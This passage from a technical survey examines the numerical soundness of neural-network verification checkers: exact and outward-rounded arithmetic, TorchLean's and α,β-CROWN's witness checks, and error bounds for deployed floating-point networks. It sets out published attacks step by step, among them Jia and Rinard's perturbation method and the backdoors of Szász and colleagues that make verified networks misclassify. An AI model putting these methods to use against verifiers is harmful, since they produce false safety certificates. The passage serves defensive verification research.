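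It is also unclear which computations the 0.032 milliseconds covers. George and colleagues write that the checker replays the exported bounds and tests the margin between scores. But according to TorchLean's documentation, the `margin-cert` command, which checks exported margin files, recomputes the margin test but not the bound propagation. If the digits test used this command, it would not have detected a false bound in a file, and 318 is the number of files whose stated bounds pass the margin test. The time doesn't show which check was run, since recomputing the scores' bounds would take only about a thousand multiplications.

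### Ordinary floating point inside the checker

The MNIST runs used Lean's built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers (binary64) without outward rounding. The soundness theorems are about real numbers and don't account for rounding errors.

These errors can affect even a single ReLU, such as the earlier one with the slanted line z ≤ s/3 + 2/3. The sample code computes 1/3 and 2/3 by floating-point division, and in binary64 both round down. At s = 1 the stored line is therefore about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ below the neuron's output. The proved ReLU rule doesn't apply to the stored line, which differs from the one in the theorem, and the endpoint test would reject it.

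An error this small would change an MNIST result only if the margin were tiny or the network had been built to amplify rounding, so the six answers are probably right. George and colleagues call them "Lean-verified", which overstates the result, because no theorem connects the program that ran to the real-number function. According to TorchLean's documentation for the general CROWN theorem, the floating-point engine needs a separate proof covering rounding and library functions.

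A further obstacle to turning such a run into a Lean theorem is that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, can't compute with built-in floating-point numbers because it treats them as opaque. According to *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, TorchLean's README, a file's acceptance by the compiled checker establishes only that the checker accepted it. A guarantee about the network also requires the checker's soundness theorem and all its assumptions, and a Lean proof requires evidence of acceptance that the kernel itself has checked. The Imandra checker doesn't provide this kernel-checked evidence either, but it runs in the exact arithmetic that its theorem covers.

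TorchLean has some of the missing parts, including a bit-level model of 32-bit floating point, written in Lean, with proofs that its outward-rounded interval operations contain the exact results. The MNIST runs didn't use this model, and speed may be one reason. In a separate experiment on training a neural controller, the stage that searches for counterexamples and retrains the network took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the 32-bit model. A checker does different work, so this factor of 80,000 doesn't carry over, but it suggests that the model is too slow for large networks.

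TorchLean's *Floating Point and Native Boundaries* distinguishes real-number theorems, rounded models, runtime floats and external results, and says that moving a claim from one to another requires a theorem or a stated assumption. A user who publishes a result should therefore name the arithmetic used. TorchLean's *Two Stage Verification Workflows* recommends recording the arithmetic along with the exact version of the external tool.

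### Leaf files from α,β-CROWN

For branch-and-bound runs, the released software checks much less than the certificates described in the paper would allow. TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* documents a format, version 0.1, that a modified α,β-CROWN setup can export. Each leaf has an input box, a list of lower bounds and a list of thresholds. Lean tests that

- each leaf's box lies inside the root box,
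- at least one lower bound in each verified leaf exceeds its threshold, and
- the dimensions and array lengths are consistent.

The file contains no slopes, multipliers or intermediate bounds, so Lean can't recompute the lower bounds. If α,β-CROWN computed a lower bound wrongly, the checker would accept it. The developers state that the solver remains trusted for these numbers. They distinguish this structural check from recomputing the bounds and comparing them, and from a full soundness proof.

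The documented tests also don't require the leaves to cover the root box. The exporter makes this worse by setting the root box to the smallest box that contains all the leaves it writes.

Suppose a run tries to verify the false property "y is at most 1.5" in the running example and splits the square at x1 = 0.4. On the leaf with x1 ≤ 0.4, y is at most 1.4, so a tool could verify that leaf correctly. If the exporter lost the other leaf, the root box in the file would shrink to x1 in [-1, 0.4]. Every listed test would pass, although the file doesn't cover the point (1, 0), where y equals 2. To catch this, a user would have to compare the root box with the intended region, and even that wouldn't reveal a gap in the middle of the region.

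This witness gives the least protection of those discussed so far. Checking it can catch a damaged file or an error in the final comparison, but all of α,β-CROWN's bound computation stays in the trusted computing base.

### Later versions

The results above come from the paper's May 2026 revision. The ICML 2026 listing for George and colleagues has a similar abstract and no further results for the checker. The code has changed faster than the paper, and Reservoir (2026), the Lean package index, lists version 1.0 on 11 May and four more releases by 4 August.

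The README describes a newer code base that uses a library called FloatLib for its arithmetic. FloatLib supports several number formats, and one of its tools reads an operation's Lean code and proves a limit on the operation's rounding error. TorchLean's developers could use these limits to widen each computed bound enough to cover the rounding error, which would bring the checker closer to its real-number theorems. The README doesn't report a complete theorem for the floating-point CROWN checker or a new run of the 30 MNIST properties.

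## Exact fractions or outward-rounded intervals in the checker

TorchLean's MNIST checker did not account for its own rounding errors. The Imandra checker avoided them by computing with fractions and took about half a minute per proof. To be reliable, a checker must either compute exactly, as Imandra does, or round every bound outward. Exact arithmetic can take much less computation than is often assumed if the checker avoids division. Outward rounding loosens the bounds only slightly in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it can use up a proof's whole margin.

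### Fractions with power-of-two denominators

Every finite binary floating-point number is a whole number divided by a power of two. For example, the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is 13,421,773/2²⁷. To add two such fractions, a program shifts one numerator until the denominators agree and then adds the numerators. To multiply them, it multiplies the numerators and adds the exponents. The program can skip the search for a common divisor that general-purpose fraction libraries usually perform after every operation.

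A checker can store a weight matrix as whole numbers multiplied by one shared power of two. Interval bound propagation needs only sums, products and comparisons, so its results stay in this form. Most of the decimal limits in a property file, such as 0.1, can't be written exactly this way. The checker can round these limits outward to nearby fractions with power-of-two denominators, and so prove the property for a slightly larger region.

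CROWN's backward pass is harder because of the upper line's slope, u/(u - l), which is 1/3 when l = -2 and u = 1. The checker can use 85/256 instead and take the intercept from the endpoint test, which gives 171/256. The new line touches the ReLU at s = 1 and lies 1/256 above it at s = -2. Rounding a slope to 8 binary digits raises the line by at most (u - l)/512. The slope α of a lower line needs no such adjustment, since every value between 0 and 1 is valid.

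### How many bits a limit needs

A 32-bit weight of size 0.001 or more is a multiple of 2⁻³³. Suppose this is true of all the weights and of the input limits. (A single weight near 10⁻⁹ would raise the 33 to 53.)

In the backward pass, a coefficient gains 8 binary digits when the checker multiplies it by a slope and 33 when it multiplies it by a weight. Intercepts from later layers are longer, but the coefficients that multiply them have passed through fewer layers and are shorter by the same amount, so intercepts don't increase the total number of digits. A limit in hidden layer k therefore has at most 33 + 33·k + 8·(k - 1) digits after the binary point, plus a few before it.

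Exact slopes, by contrast, each have their own denominator, about as long as the limits they come from. A sum over 50 unstable neurons needs a common denominator, which can be 50 times as long. The limits in the next layer are then that long too, and so are the denominators of their slopes.

| Hidden layer | Denominator with 8-digit slopes | Denominator with exact slopes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 bits | 66 bits |
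| 2 | 107 bits | about 3,300 bits |
| 3 | 148 bits | about 165,000 bits |
| 4 | 189 bits | about 8 million bits |
| 6 | 271 bits | about 20 billion bits |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which the denominators share no factors, but long numbers rarely share large factors anyway. By the sixth layer a single limit could fill more than 2 gigabytes. With short slopes, the final bound for a network like those in ACAS Xu needs 312 bits after the binary point and fits in five or six 64-bit words. A network with 34 layers of weights would need about 1,400 bits. Because the weights stay short, the time to multiply a number by a weight grows only in proportion to the number's length.

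After confirming a limit, the checker can also shorten it by rounding it outward to, say, 32 binary digits. The looser limit is still valid, and only the coefficients within a single pass then get longer.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) addresses the same problem in a different calculation. Its certifier bounds how fast a network's outputs can change, which requires an upper limit on how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. It computes this limit by multiplying the matrix's transpose by the matrix and repeating this on the result. Each round doubles the length of the numbers, so 33 binary digits would become about 135,000 after 12 rounds. The certifier therefore rescales the matrix after every round, cuts its entries to 16 decimal places, and adds a proved bound on the resulting error.

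Even so, the calculation took 20 minutes for a Fashion MNIST network with 1,664 hidden neurons and hours for a CIFAR-10 network with larger inputs. It runs only once per network, and checking each output afterwards takes about 8 milliseconds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) runs the same iteration in 64-bit floating point and tracks the rounding error. Murray proves that the result is never below the true value and finds this version orders of magnitude faster than exact fractions. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two designs, although neither program checks CROWN bounds.

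### What a rounded sum can lose

Almost all the work in a checker consists of dot products, sums of the form x₁·y₁ + … + xₙ·yₙ. Brower, Caday and Gunnels (2026), in *Providing Accuracy Guarantees for the Fixed-Point Emulation of Matrix Multiplication*, recall a standard bound on the rounding error of such a sum:

|computed - exact| ≤ n·u·(|x₁·y₁| + … + |xₙ·yₙ|)

Here u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers (binary32) and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers (binary64). The bound holds for any order of addition, assuming rounding to nearest and no overflow or underflow.

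| 1,000 terms | binary32 | binary64 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes add up to 1 | 0.00006 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Each term has size 1 | 0.06 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The real error is usually much smaller, because some roundings go up and others go down. Brower and colleagues calculate the spread of the error by assuming that rounding errors are independent. For 1,000 positive terms of size about 1, their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0003 to 0.0006 in binary32, about a hundredth of the worst case. A checker can't rely on this smaller figure, because the errors may not be independent, and someone who chooses the weights can make them add up.

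Outward rounding also keeps rounding errors from cancelling, because every rounding of an upper limit goes up, by half a step on average and a full step at worst. For the same 1,000 terms, the upper limit would typically be about 0.02 too high in binary32, and the worst case doubles to about 0.12. Both figures are about 500 million times smaller in binary64.

Whether rounding error matters depends on the margin and on how large the terms are before they cancel. In the running example, the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 comes from adding (x1 + x2)/2 and (x1 - x2)/2, which cancels the x2 terms. A backward pass gets much of its tightness from this kind of cancellation, but the rounding error still depends on the sizes of the terms that cancelled.

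Take a pass through seven layers of 1,000 neurons, and let T be the total size of all the terms at a layer, with each coefficient multiplied by its neuron's largest output. Rounding then loosens the bound by roughly 2·7·1,000·u·T at worst:

| T | binary32 | binary64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 0.0000016 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 800,000 | 0.0016 |

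A margin of 0.5, as in the property "y is at most 3.5", can disappear in binary32 once T reaches about 600, but in binary64 only once T reaches about 320 billion. Depth is a problem mainly because T can grow from layer to layer. If each layer multiplies T by 10, six more layers multiply it by a million. That would ruin a binary32 proof that had ample margin before those layers, while a binary64 proof would probably still have enough.

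### Outward rounding inside GPUPoly and PyRAT

Two verifiers already round outward while they search for a proof. One is GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly mentioned earlier, from *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021). It replaces each coefficient in the backward pass with an outward-rounded interval. It also widens the terms of every sum by one floating-point step, because the network may add its terms in a different order.

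Müller and colleagues say this doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. It also rules out the standard matrix libraries, which don't offer this kind of rounding, so the team wrote its own multiplication routine. The results on an Nvidia V100 GPU were still fast for most networks:

| Network | Neurons | Training | Largest input change | Images proved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
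| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | normal | 8/255 | 7,291 of 9,844 | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | 48,000 | to be verifiable | 3/10 | 8,809 of 9,703 | 0.54 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | against attacks | 1/500 | 648 of 823 | 397 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | to be verifiable | 8/255 | 268 of 372 | 16.9 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 967,000 | to be verifiable | 8/255 | 229 of 356 | 34.5 ms |

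The two ResNet18 rows differ by a factor of more than 20,000. When a network is trained to be verifiable, most of its neurons are clearly on or off, so GPUPoly can stop their backward passes early. A factor of two or three for intervals is small by comparison, but the overhead of outward rounding is unknown because no run used ordinary coefficients.

The loss of precision can matter more than the running time. Murray ran GPUPoly in binary32 on five image classifiers, and on four of them it certified almost nothing. Even after a change that made GPUPoly allow too little for rounding error, it lost most of the certificates on three classifiers that it would have produced in real arithmetic. Some of this loss comes from allowing for rounding in the network as well as in the verifier. The loss is still consistent with the estimates above, and I-style interval coefficients in binary32 look like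 a poor choice for a checker.

PyRAT (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*) uses several relaxations, including zonotopes, which represent each neuron as a linear function of shared unknowns between -1 and 1. Its sound mode rounds each operation in the most pessimistic direction. This mode works only on a CPU, because PyRAT uses PyTorch on the GPU and can't change the rounding direction there. GPUPoly rounds in both directions on a GPU, so the obstacle seems to be the standard routines rather than the hardware.

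With its best settings, PyRAT proved 138 of 186 ACAS Xu properties, refuted 47 and left one open, in a total of 2,921 seconds. On a medium-sized CIFAR-100 network it proved 32 of 100 properties in 6,277 seconds, but that run used a GPU and so had no protection against rounding errors. Lemesle and colleagues say that users can switch off the sound mode for speed, but they do not measure the speedup. PyRAT is also one of two tools that gave no wrong answers on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples. That is encouraging, though the benchmark tests for much more than rounding errors.

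GPUPoly keeps an interval for every coefficient, but a checker can keep intervals only for the coefficients on the network's inputs, which can be negative. The output z of a ReLU is never negative, so if its exact coefficient is at most g, replacing that coefficient with g can only raise an upper bound. The checker can therefore round each of these coefficients up and continue with that single number. When it then multiplies by a slope, the endpoint test supplies an intercept that covers the rounding, or, for a lower line, the rounded product is equivalent to using a slightly different α.

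The checker can also keep using the fast matrix libraries. It computes the ordinary product and a second product from the absolute values of the entries, then adds n·u times the second to the first, plus a little extra because the second is also rounded. In the example with 1,000 terms of size 1, this loosens the bound by 0.06 in binary32 instead of the typical 0.02, but it may be much faster.

### What each design asks the user to trust

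An exact checker depends on a library for arbitrarily long integers. Such libraries are large and heavily optimised, often with parts in assembly language, but they are widely used and their correct behaviour is easy to specify. Exact SCIP relies on GMP, MPFR and Boost. A checker with short slopes might not need such a library, because the formula for the number of bits gives the required length in advance. The program could then use fixed-size integers and reject the witness if one overflows.

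Exact arithmetic also makes it easier to prove the checker correct, because the program computes the same function that the theorem describes. Tobler and colleagues verified the code that runs, using the language Dafny, whose real numbers compile to fractions of unlimited length. Murray proved the floating-point theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the experiments used a separate, unverified Python certifier.

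Outward rounding needs no special library, but it depends on details that programmers usually ignore. Many programs set the processor to round down, compute a + b for the lower limit, then set it to round up and compute a + b again for the upper limit. A compiler that assumes the rounding direction never changes may compute the sum once and use it for both limits. The interval then has zero width and may miss the exact result. Some systems also replace very small results with 0, so a tiny positive upper limit becomes 0, which is too low. If an overflow leads to "not a number", both ≤ and > comparisons with it are false. The checker should therefore accept only when "bound ≤ threshold" is true, because accepting whenever "bound > threshold" is false would let an invalid bound through.

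If each operation rounds outward, the interval contains the exact result of a sum in any order. The same holds for fused operations, which multiply and add with a single rounding. However, the floating-point result of a different program can fall outside the interval. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that an interval computed in one order contains the floating-point result for that order but may not contain the result for another. For example, 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives exactly 16,777,218 in binary32, with no rounding, so the interval has zero width. Adding the ones one at a time gives 16,777,216, which is outside that interval.

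The method with two matrix products avoids the rounding modes but relies on the library meeting the error bound. This assumption now needs checking because libraries can emulate binary64 products on hardware built for low-precision AI workloads, by converting the matrices to integers and splitting the work into many small integer products. Brower and colleagues prove how many bits such a method must keep to preserve the classical bound. In exact arithmetic, the bound held on every adversarial and random input they tested. A developer build of Nvidia's cuBLAS library using their rules for the number of bits earned grade A on a published accuracy test, though it fell back to ordinary binary64 when the inputs varied most in size. A checker that used a library without such a guarantee could accept a false witness.

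The same technique might eventually speed up exact checkers, whose matrices already consist of whole numbers. It would have to keep every bit. Ozaki-II, the newer of the two main schemes, does this for the integer part of the calculation, while the original scheme drops some low-order terms. However, work so far has aimed for binary64 accuracy, and 300-bit numbers would need many more of the small products.

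### Intervals first, exact arithmetic for close calls

Exact arithmetic helps most when the margin is tiny or zero. The two-neuron network in the NeuralSAT example had a proof without a case split, but the proof needed a slope of exactly 2/3 and gave a bound of exactly 0, so neither rounded intervals nor slopes shortened to a few digits could confirm it. An exact checker also gives the same verdict on every machine, while two interval checkers may give different verdicts on a close case.

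Intervals are most useful for large networks with ordinary margins. In the worst case, recomputing every limit takes about 4 million multiplications for an ACAS Xu network and about 32 billion for six layers of 1,024 neurons. If a checker could do 10 million exact multiplications a second, which is only a guess, the small network would take less than half a second and the large one almost an hour. With binary64 intervals, the large one would probably take a minute or so, even on a CPU.

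A hybrid checker gets most of both. It reads the weights and the property exactly and computes the witness's bound with binary64 intervals. The result is a pair of numbers, A and B, with the exact value of the bound between them. For a property of the form "y is at most τ", there are three cases:

- If B ≤ τ, the checker accepts the bound.
- If A > τ, it rejects the bound, since exact arithmetic would reject it too.
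- Otherwise it repeats the calculation exactly.

In exact SCIP, Hojny and colleagues keep a floating-point copy of every exact variable bound, rounded outward, so that most steps can use the faster copy. They also mark the components that are safe in exact mode, and the solver skips the rest. A hybrid checker could mark its components in the same way to keep ordinary floating-point code out of its proofs.

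The hybrid saves more time when fewer leaves are too close to the threshold for intervals to decide. Branch and bound tends to produce some of these, because a verifier closes a case as soon as its bound passes the threshold. In the 2022 Marabou experiment, only 77 of 1.46 million leaves needed a more precise solver. If exact arithmetic took 1,000 times as long per leaf, using it on that share of the leaves would add only about 5% to the total time. But Marabou's checker didn't round outward, and an interval checker might find more leaves it can't decide.

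The hybrid's drawback is that it puts both kinds of arithmetic in the trusted computing base. The exporter can avoid this by running the interval calculation and reworking cases with narrow margins before it writes the file, as suggested earlier for α,β-CROWN leaves. The checker then needs only interval arithmetic, and the rework stays outside the trusted computing base, as with repaired duals.

The choice can follow from the earlier estimate. Let E be 2·L·n·2⁻⁵³·T for a network with L layers of n neurons, and compare it with the smallest margin in the witness:

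| Situation | Arithmetic for the checker |
|---|---|
| A few hundred neurons, any depth up to about ten layers | Exact, with 8- to 16-digit slopes |
| Thousands of neurons or more, all margins above 10·E | Binary64 intervals |
| Thousands of neurons or more, a few margins below 10·E | Binary64 intervals after the exporter has improved those cases, or the hybrid |
| Great depth, with T so large that most margins are below 10·E | Exact, with confirmed limits rounded outward between layers |
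| A margin of zero | Exact, with full fractions for the slopes that need them |

The factor of 10 and the size limits are rules of thumb, and nobody has tested them on real witnesses. Binary32 isn't in the table because its only advantages are speed and memory, and it leaves too little room for error on networks large enough for those to matter.

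## What an accepted witness proves about the deployed network

If a checker uses sound arithmetic and derives every intermediate bound from the stored network, then its acceptance of a witness proves that f(x) has the encoded property for every point x in the encoded input region. Here f is the function that the stored weights define in real arithmetic.

The deployed network is a program that approximates f. The theorem can be true while the program breaks the property, for several reasons:

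| Difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | The checker reads the 32-bit file, but the product ships a 16-bit copy |
| Input region | The property file limits pixels to [0, 1], but the application supplies values from 0 to 255 |
| Precision | The program rounds after almost every operation |
| Order of operations | A graphics processor adds the same terms in a different order |

A mistake in the property file can make the theorem vacuous. If the lower limit on x1 is above its upper limit, the region contains no points and every property holds, so a checker should confirm that no lower limit exceeds its upper limit. Tools can also read the same file differently. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so each tool needed its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the parsers accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes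 with parsers for use in several programming languages.

Rounding matters even if every file is right. Suppose the running example has a third hidden neuron that always outputs 1 and feeds into y with a weight of 16,777,216, and y has a bias of -16,777,216. In real arithmetic the two cancel, so y is still z1 + z2. For x1 in [0.9, 1] and x2 in [-0.05, 0.05], both original neurons are on and y = 2·x1, which is at least 1.8. An exact checker will therefore accept a witness for "y is at least 1.5".

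When this network runs in binary32 at (1, 0), z1 and z2 are both 1. If the program starts with 16,777,216 and adds z1 and z2 one at a time, neither addition changes the sum, and subtracting the bias leaves y = 0. If the program adds z1 and z2 first, it gets the correct answer, 2.

### Attacks on real verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, which writes the robustness question as a mixed-integer program and gives it to Gurobi. They trained one small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their attack has three steps:

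1. Darken a test image that MIPVerify calls robust until a further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would change the answer.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted variation of this image on which the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Change small patches of that variation at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel at a time, and keep the changes that reduce the lead.

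The experiment tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, the network misclassified an image that MIPVerify had proved it would classify correctly. The Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these failures, and the method with the fewest accounted for 8.

MIPVerify's claim about each image was the same for all five methods, so the spread from 8 to 32 must come from the network's execution. Gurobi's rounding may also have made some of the claims false in real arithmetic, but the experiment doesn't show how many. An exact checker would have rejected any witness for a false claim and accepted valid witnesses for the rest.

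CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection, since it verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard then built a network specifically for attacking CROWN. One class always scores 0.0000001, and the other class's score comes from a ReLU whose bias is chosen so that its pre-activation only just reaches 0. CROWN proves that this neuron never turns on, but in floating point it does, and the attack found misclassified inputs with all five methods. A final layer that multiplies the scores by ten million would make them look normal.

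Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certified radii, the distances within which a classifier's answer is claimed not to change. For neural networks, they moved a test image towards the nearest decision boundary in steps of 0.00001 until the classification changed. The attack succeeded if a verifier then certified the original image as safe up to that distance.

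The error could have come from the verifier, the network's execution or the calculation of the distance. Jin and colleagues examined some of these separately for linear classifiers. Among the larger classifiers with random weights, the attack succeeded on about 50% when they computed the distance in ordinary floating point, and on about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper bound on it. When they also computed the certified radius with outward rounding, the attack never succeeded. They didn't repeat these tests for neural networks.

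Murray's attack isolates errors caused by the network's execution, because it targets Tobler and colleagues' formally verified certifier, which computes in exact fractions, and Murray rechecked every counterexample in exact arithmetic. For ordinary networks in binary32, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of about 0.000002 or less, and none at the usual radii with pixels restricted to the 256 standard levels.

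Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, the search found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently.

| Target | Successful attacks | Source of the error |
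|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, two convolutional networks (Jia and Rinard) | 82 of 320 | Execution, and possibly the verifier |
| β-CROWN, one hidden neuron (Jin and colleagues) | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) | Not separated |
| Mixed-integer program, 100 hidden neurons (Jin and colleagues) | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) | Not separated |
| The same, with positive hidden weights (Jin and colleagues) | 5,108 of 8,406 (60.8%) | Not separated |
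| Exact certifier, altered MNIST network (Murray) | 24 of 9,549 (0.25%) | Execution |
| Exact certifier, altered Fashion MNIST network (Murray) | 204 (2.5%) | Execution |
| Exact certifier, altered CIFAR-10 network (Murray) | 370 (7.9%) | Execution |

The high rates for the mixed-integer program may come from Gurobi's tolerances, since each counterexample was just beyond the boundary. A checker would catch that kind of error, but not the errors in the last three rows, where the certifier's arithmetic was already exact.

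### When the order of additions changes

*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, shows that outward rounding covers the deployed network only if the intervals follow the network's order of additions, as in the earlier example of 16,777,216 + 1 + 1. When the order and the floating-point format match, rounding the interval's limits outward at each addition guarantees that the network's rounded sum lies between them.

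CROWN's backward pass multiplies weights from different layers together, which the network never does. Because its operations don't correspond to the network's, matching the order of operations is not enough to make CROWN bounds hold for the deployed program. Rounding the backward pass outward ensures that the bounds hold for the network in real arithmetic, but not for the deployed program. Only forward interval propagation can follow that program step by step.

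To test actual verifiers, Szász and co-authors hid backdoors in an MNIST network. Each backdoor contains a neuron that adds constants like those in the example, so its result depends on the precision or the order of addition. One of the possible results makes the network shift every answer to the wrong class. Accuracy is 98.11% when the backdoor is inactive and 0.11% when it is active.

They tried the order-sensitive networks in eight settings, combining two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They also ran ten verifier configurations, including three of β-CROWN, on the first 100 test images:

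| Backdoor | Settings that activated it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Every run in the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Most of the configurations that missed a backdoor reported that 97 of the 100 images were robust, the same as for the original network. With Order1, one library on a CPU gave normal answers for single images but wrong ones for batches of ten, so someone testing a network one image at a time could see nothing wrong.

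Order3 is the weakest evidence of practical danger, because no tested setting activated it. The large weights would also be easy to notice, though an attacker could spread them over several layers.

Finding the worst order of addition is difficult. For example, adding the largest numbers first doesn't always give the smallest result. With 16,777,216 and three copies of 1.25, it gives 16,777,222 in binary32, while adding the small numbers first gives 16,777,220. Szász and his co-authors suspect that the general problem is NP-hard. A checker can avoid it by using the standard bound on the rounding error of a dot product, which holds for every order but is somewhat looser.

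### Adding the execution error to a witness

Murray uses this bound to track the difference between the real-arithmetic network and the floating-point one, layer by layer. Each layer amplifies the difference it receives and adds its own rounding errors. Murray calculates both effects from the norms of whole weight matrices. A witness also contains limits on individual neurons, so a checker can do the same calculation neuron by neuron.

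Consider a neuron with n inputs z_j, weights w_j and bias b. Suppose that |z_j| is at most M_j over the whole region, and that the deployed network's value for z_j is off by at most D_j. The neuron's pre-activation is then off by at most

D = Σ |w_j|·D_j + k·(Σ |w_j|·(M_j + D_j) + |b|)

where k = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ - 1, or about (n + 1)·u, and u is 2⁻²⁴ in binary32. The first sum carries earlier errors forward, and the rest is new rounding. Applying the ReLU doesn't round and can't increase the difference, so D also holds for the neuron's output. The checker starts with D_j = 0 at the inputs, provided the network receives them as exact floating-point numbers. (Results close to zero need a tiny additional term.)

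If the last layer's error is at most E and the witness proves y ≤ τ - E in real arithmetic, the deployed network satisfies y ≤ τ.

In the original running example, the error is at most 6·u at each hidden neuron and at most about 24·u, or 0.0000014, at the output. The witness for y ≤ 3 therefore still proves y ≤ 3.5 for the binary32 network, in any order of addition. In the version with the large constant, the same formula gives an error bound of about 11. The real-arithmetic bound of 1.8 exceeds the required 1.5 by only 0.3, which is less than this error bound, so the checker would reject the witness.

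The error bound also assumes that no number overflows. The checker can test this layer by layer, using the error bound already proved for one layer to show that the next layer's sums stay within range. Murray alternates the two steps this way, which avoids circular reasoning.

When a property compares two outputs, y1 and y2, a single backward pass for y1 - y2 lets common terms cancel. But the deployed network rounds y1 and y2 separately, so the checker must add their rounding errors.

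The branch tree and the multipliers don't have to change. They still prove the real-arithmetic bound, and the execution error is accounted for once, at the end. The main change is that the verifier should aim for τ - E instead of τ.

The margin has to come from the network's weights and limits. A fixed margin, such as 0.0001, would be simpler but would give no guarantee. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the rounding error in the certified radius reached about 1,000.

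### What the error term costs

Murray's results for Lipschitz certificates give some idea of how many proofs would still hold after subtracting error. These certificates multiply the size of the input change by a limit on how fast the outputs can change. The certifier starts from the deployed network's output at one input, so it subtracts one error term for that input and another for the surrounding region. A CROWN witness needs only the term for the region because its bound doesn't use a measured output.

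| Network, in binary32 | Certified in real arithmetic | With worst-case error terms | With measured sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (handwritten characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The last column replaces some worst-case estimates with measurements from a binary64 run of the same network, plus an allowance for that run's error. The intermediate bounds in a witness might bring a similar improvement, since they also limit how large the neurons' values can get. Nobody seems to have tested this.

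Murray attributes the loss on CIFAR-10 to the inputs. Rounding errors grow with the size of the whole image, while the certificate's margin is on the scale of the permitted change. The image is about 207 times as large as the change on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times on EMNIST-ByClass. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture and lost only 1.16 percentage points.

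The certifier rejected all the false certificates from the attacks, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii. Including the error terms eliminated no certificates in binary64 but eliminated all of them in 16-bit floating point.

A user still has to know how the deployed program computes. The formula covers ordinary dot products summed in any order, with rounding to nearest. It doesn't cover Winograd convolutions, which calculate different intermediate values and were the easiest target in Jia and Rinard's experiment. Some systems also replace very small results with zero, which requires a larger allowance. An extended witness should therefore state the number format and the permitted methods of calculation.

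### Changing the network or the verifier instead

Another possibility is to make the deployed network compute exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations and weights to fixed grids. If both are multiples of 1/256, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/65,536. If the program's error is less than half of that spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. The network must then round each layer's output back to the coarser grid, and the witness has to cover that rounding too.

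Some verifiers model floating-point execution directly. According to Murray, FMIPVerify does this with mixed-integer linear programming, using intervals to allow for rounding. Its published tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. Other tools translate the network into C and give it to a general program verifier. One benchmark for this approach includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, but verifiers solve few of its problems.

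Jia and Rinard point out that an exact mixed-integer solver's answer applies only to a network that also runs exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that could run networks exactly.

### When a witness and a counterexample disagree

VNN-COMP has the same problem with counterexamples, which its organisers judge by running the network. The 2026 rules described earlier allow no tolerance on the input and 0.0001 on the output. Ladner and colleagues kept the output tolerance because a real counterexample can narrowly fail the check when different software runs the network.

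Under these rules, the output of one particular floating-point execution determines whether a result counts as correct. In the network with the large constant, a verifier could prove "y is at least 1.5" with a valid witness. If the reference software added the constant first, it would output 0 at (1, 0), and the verifier would lose 150 points. For the opposite property, "y is at most 1.5", the point (1, 0) is a real counterexample with y = 2, but the same run would miss the violation by far more than 0.0001, and the organisers would reject the counterexample.

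Such conflicts are probably rare on ordinary benchmarks. But if the organisers start requiring proofs for "holds" answers, as they hope to, they will have to say whether the property concerns the real-number function or the reference execution. If it concerns the reference execution, every witness would need an error term.

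## What checking costs compared with re-running or verifying the verifier

If every "holds" answer comes with a witness, a checker has to run for each one. How much computation this saves over re-running the verifier depends on what the verifier spent its time on. Checking saves nothing for plain CROWN bounds but can reduce computation by a factor of 200 for optimised slopes, although slower arithmetic may cancel that saving.

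### Counting multiplications

For a network with n inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, almost all the work is multiplying numbers by weights, so counting those multiplications is enough.

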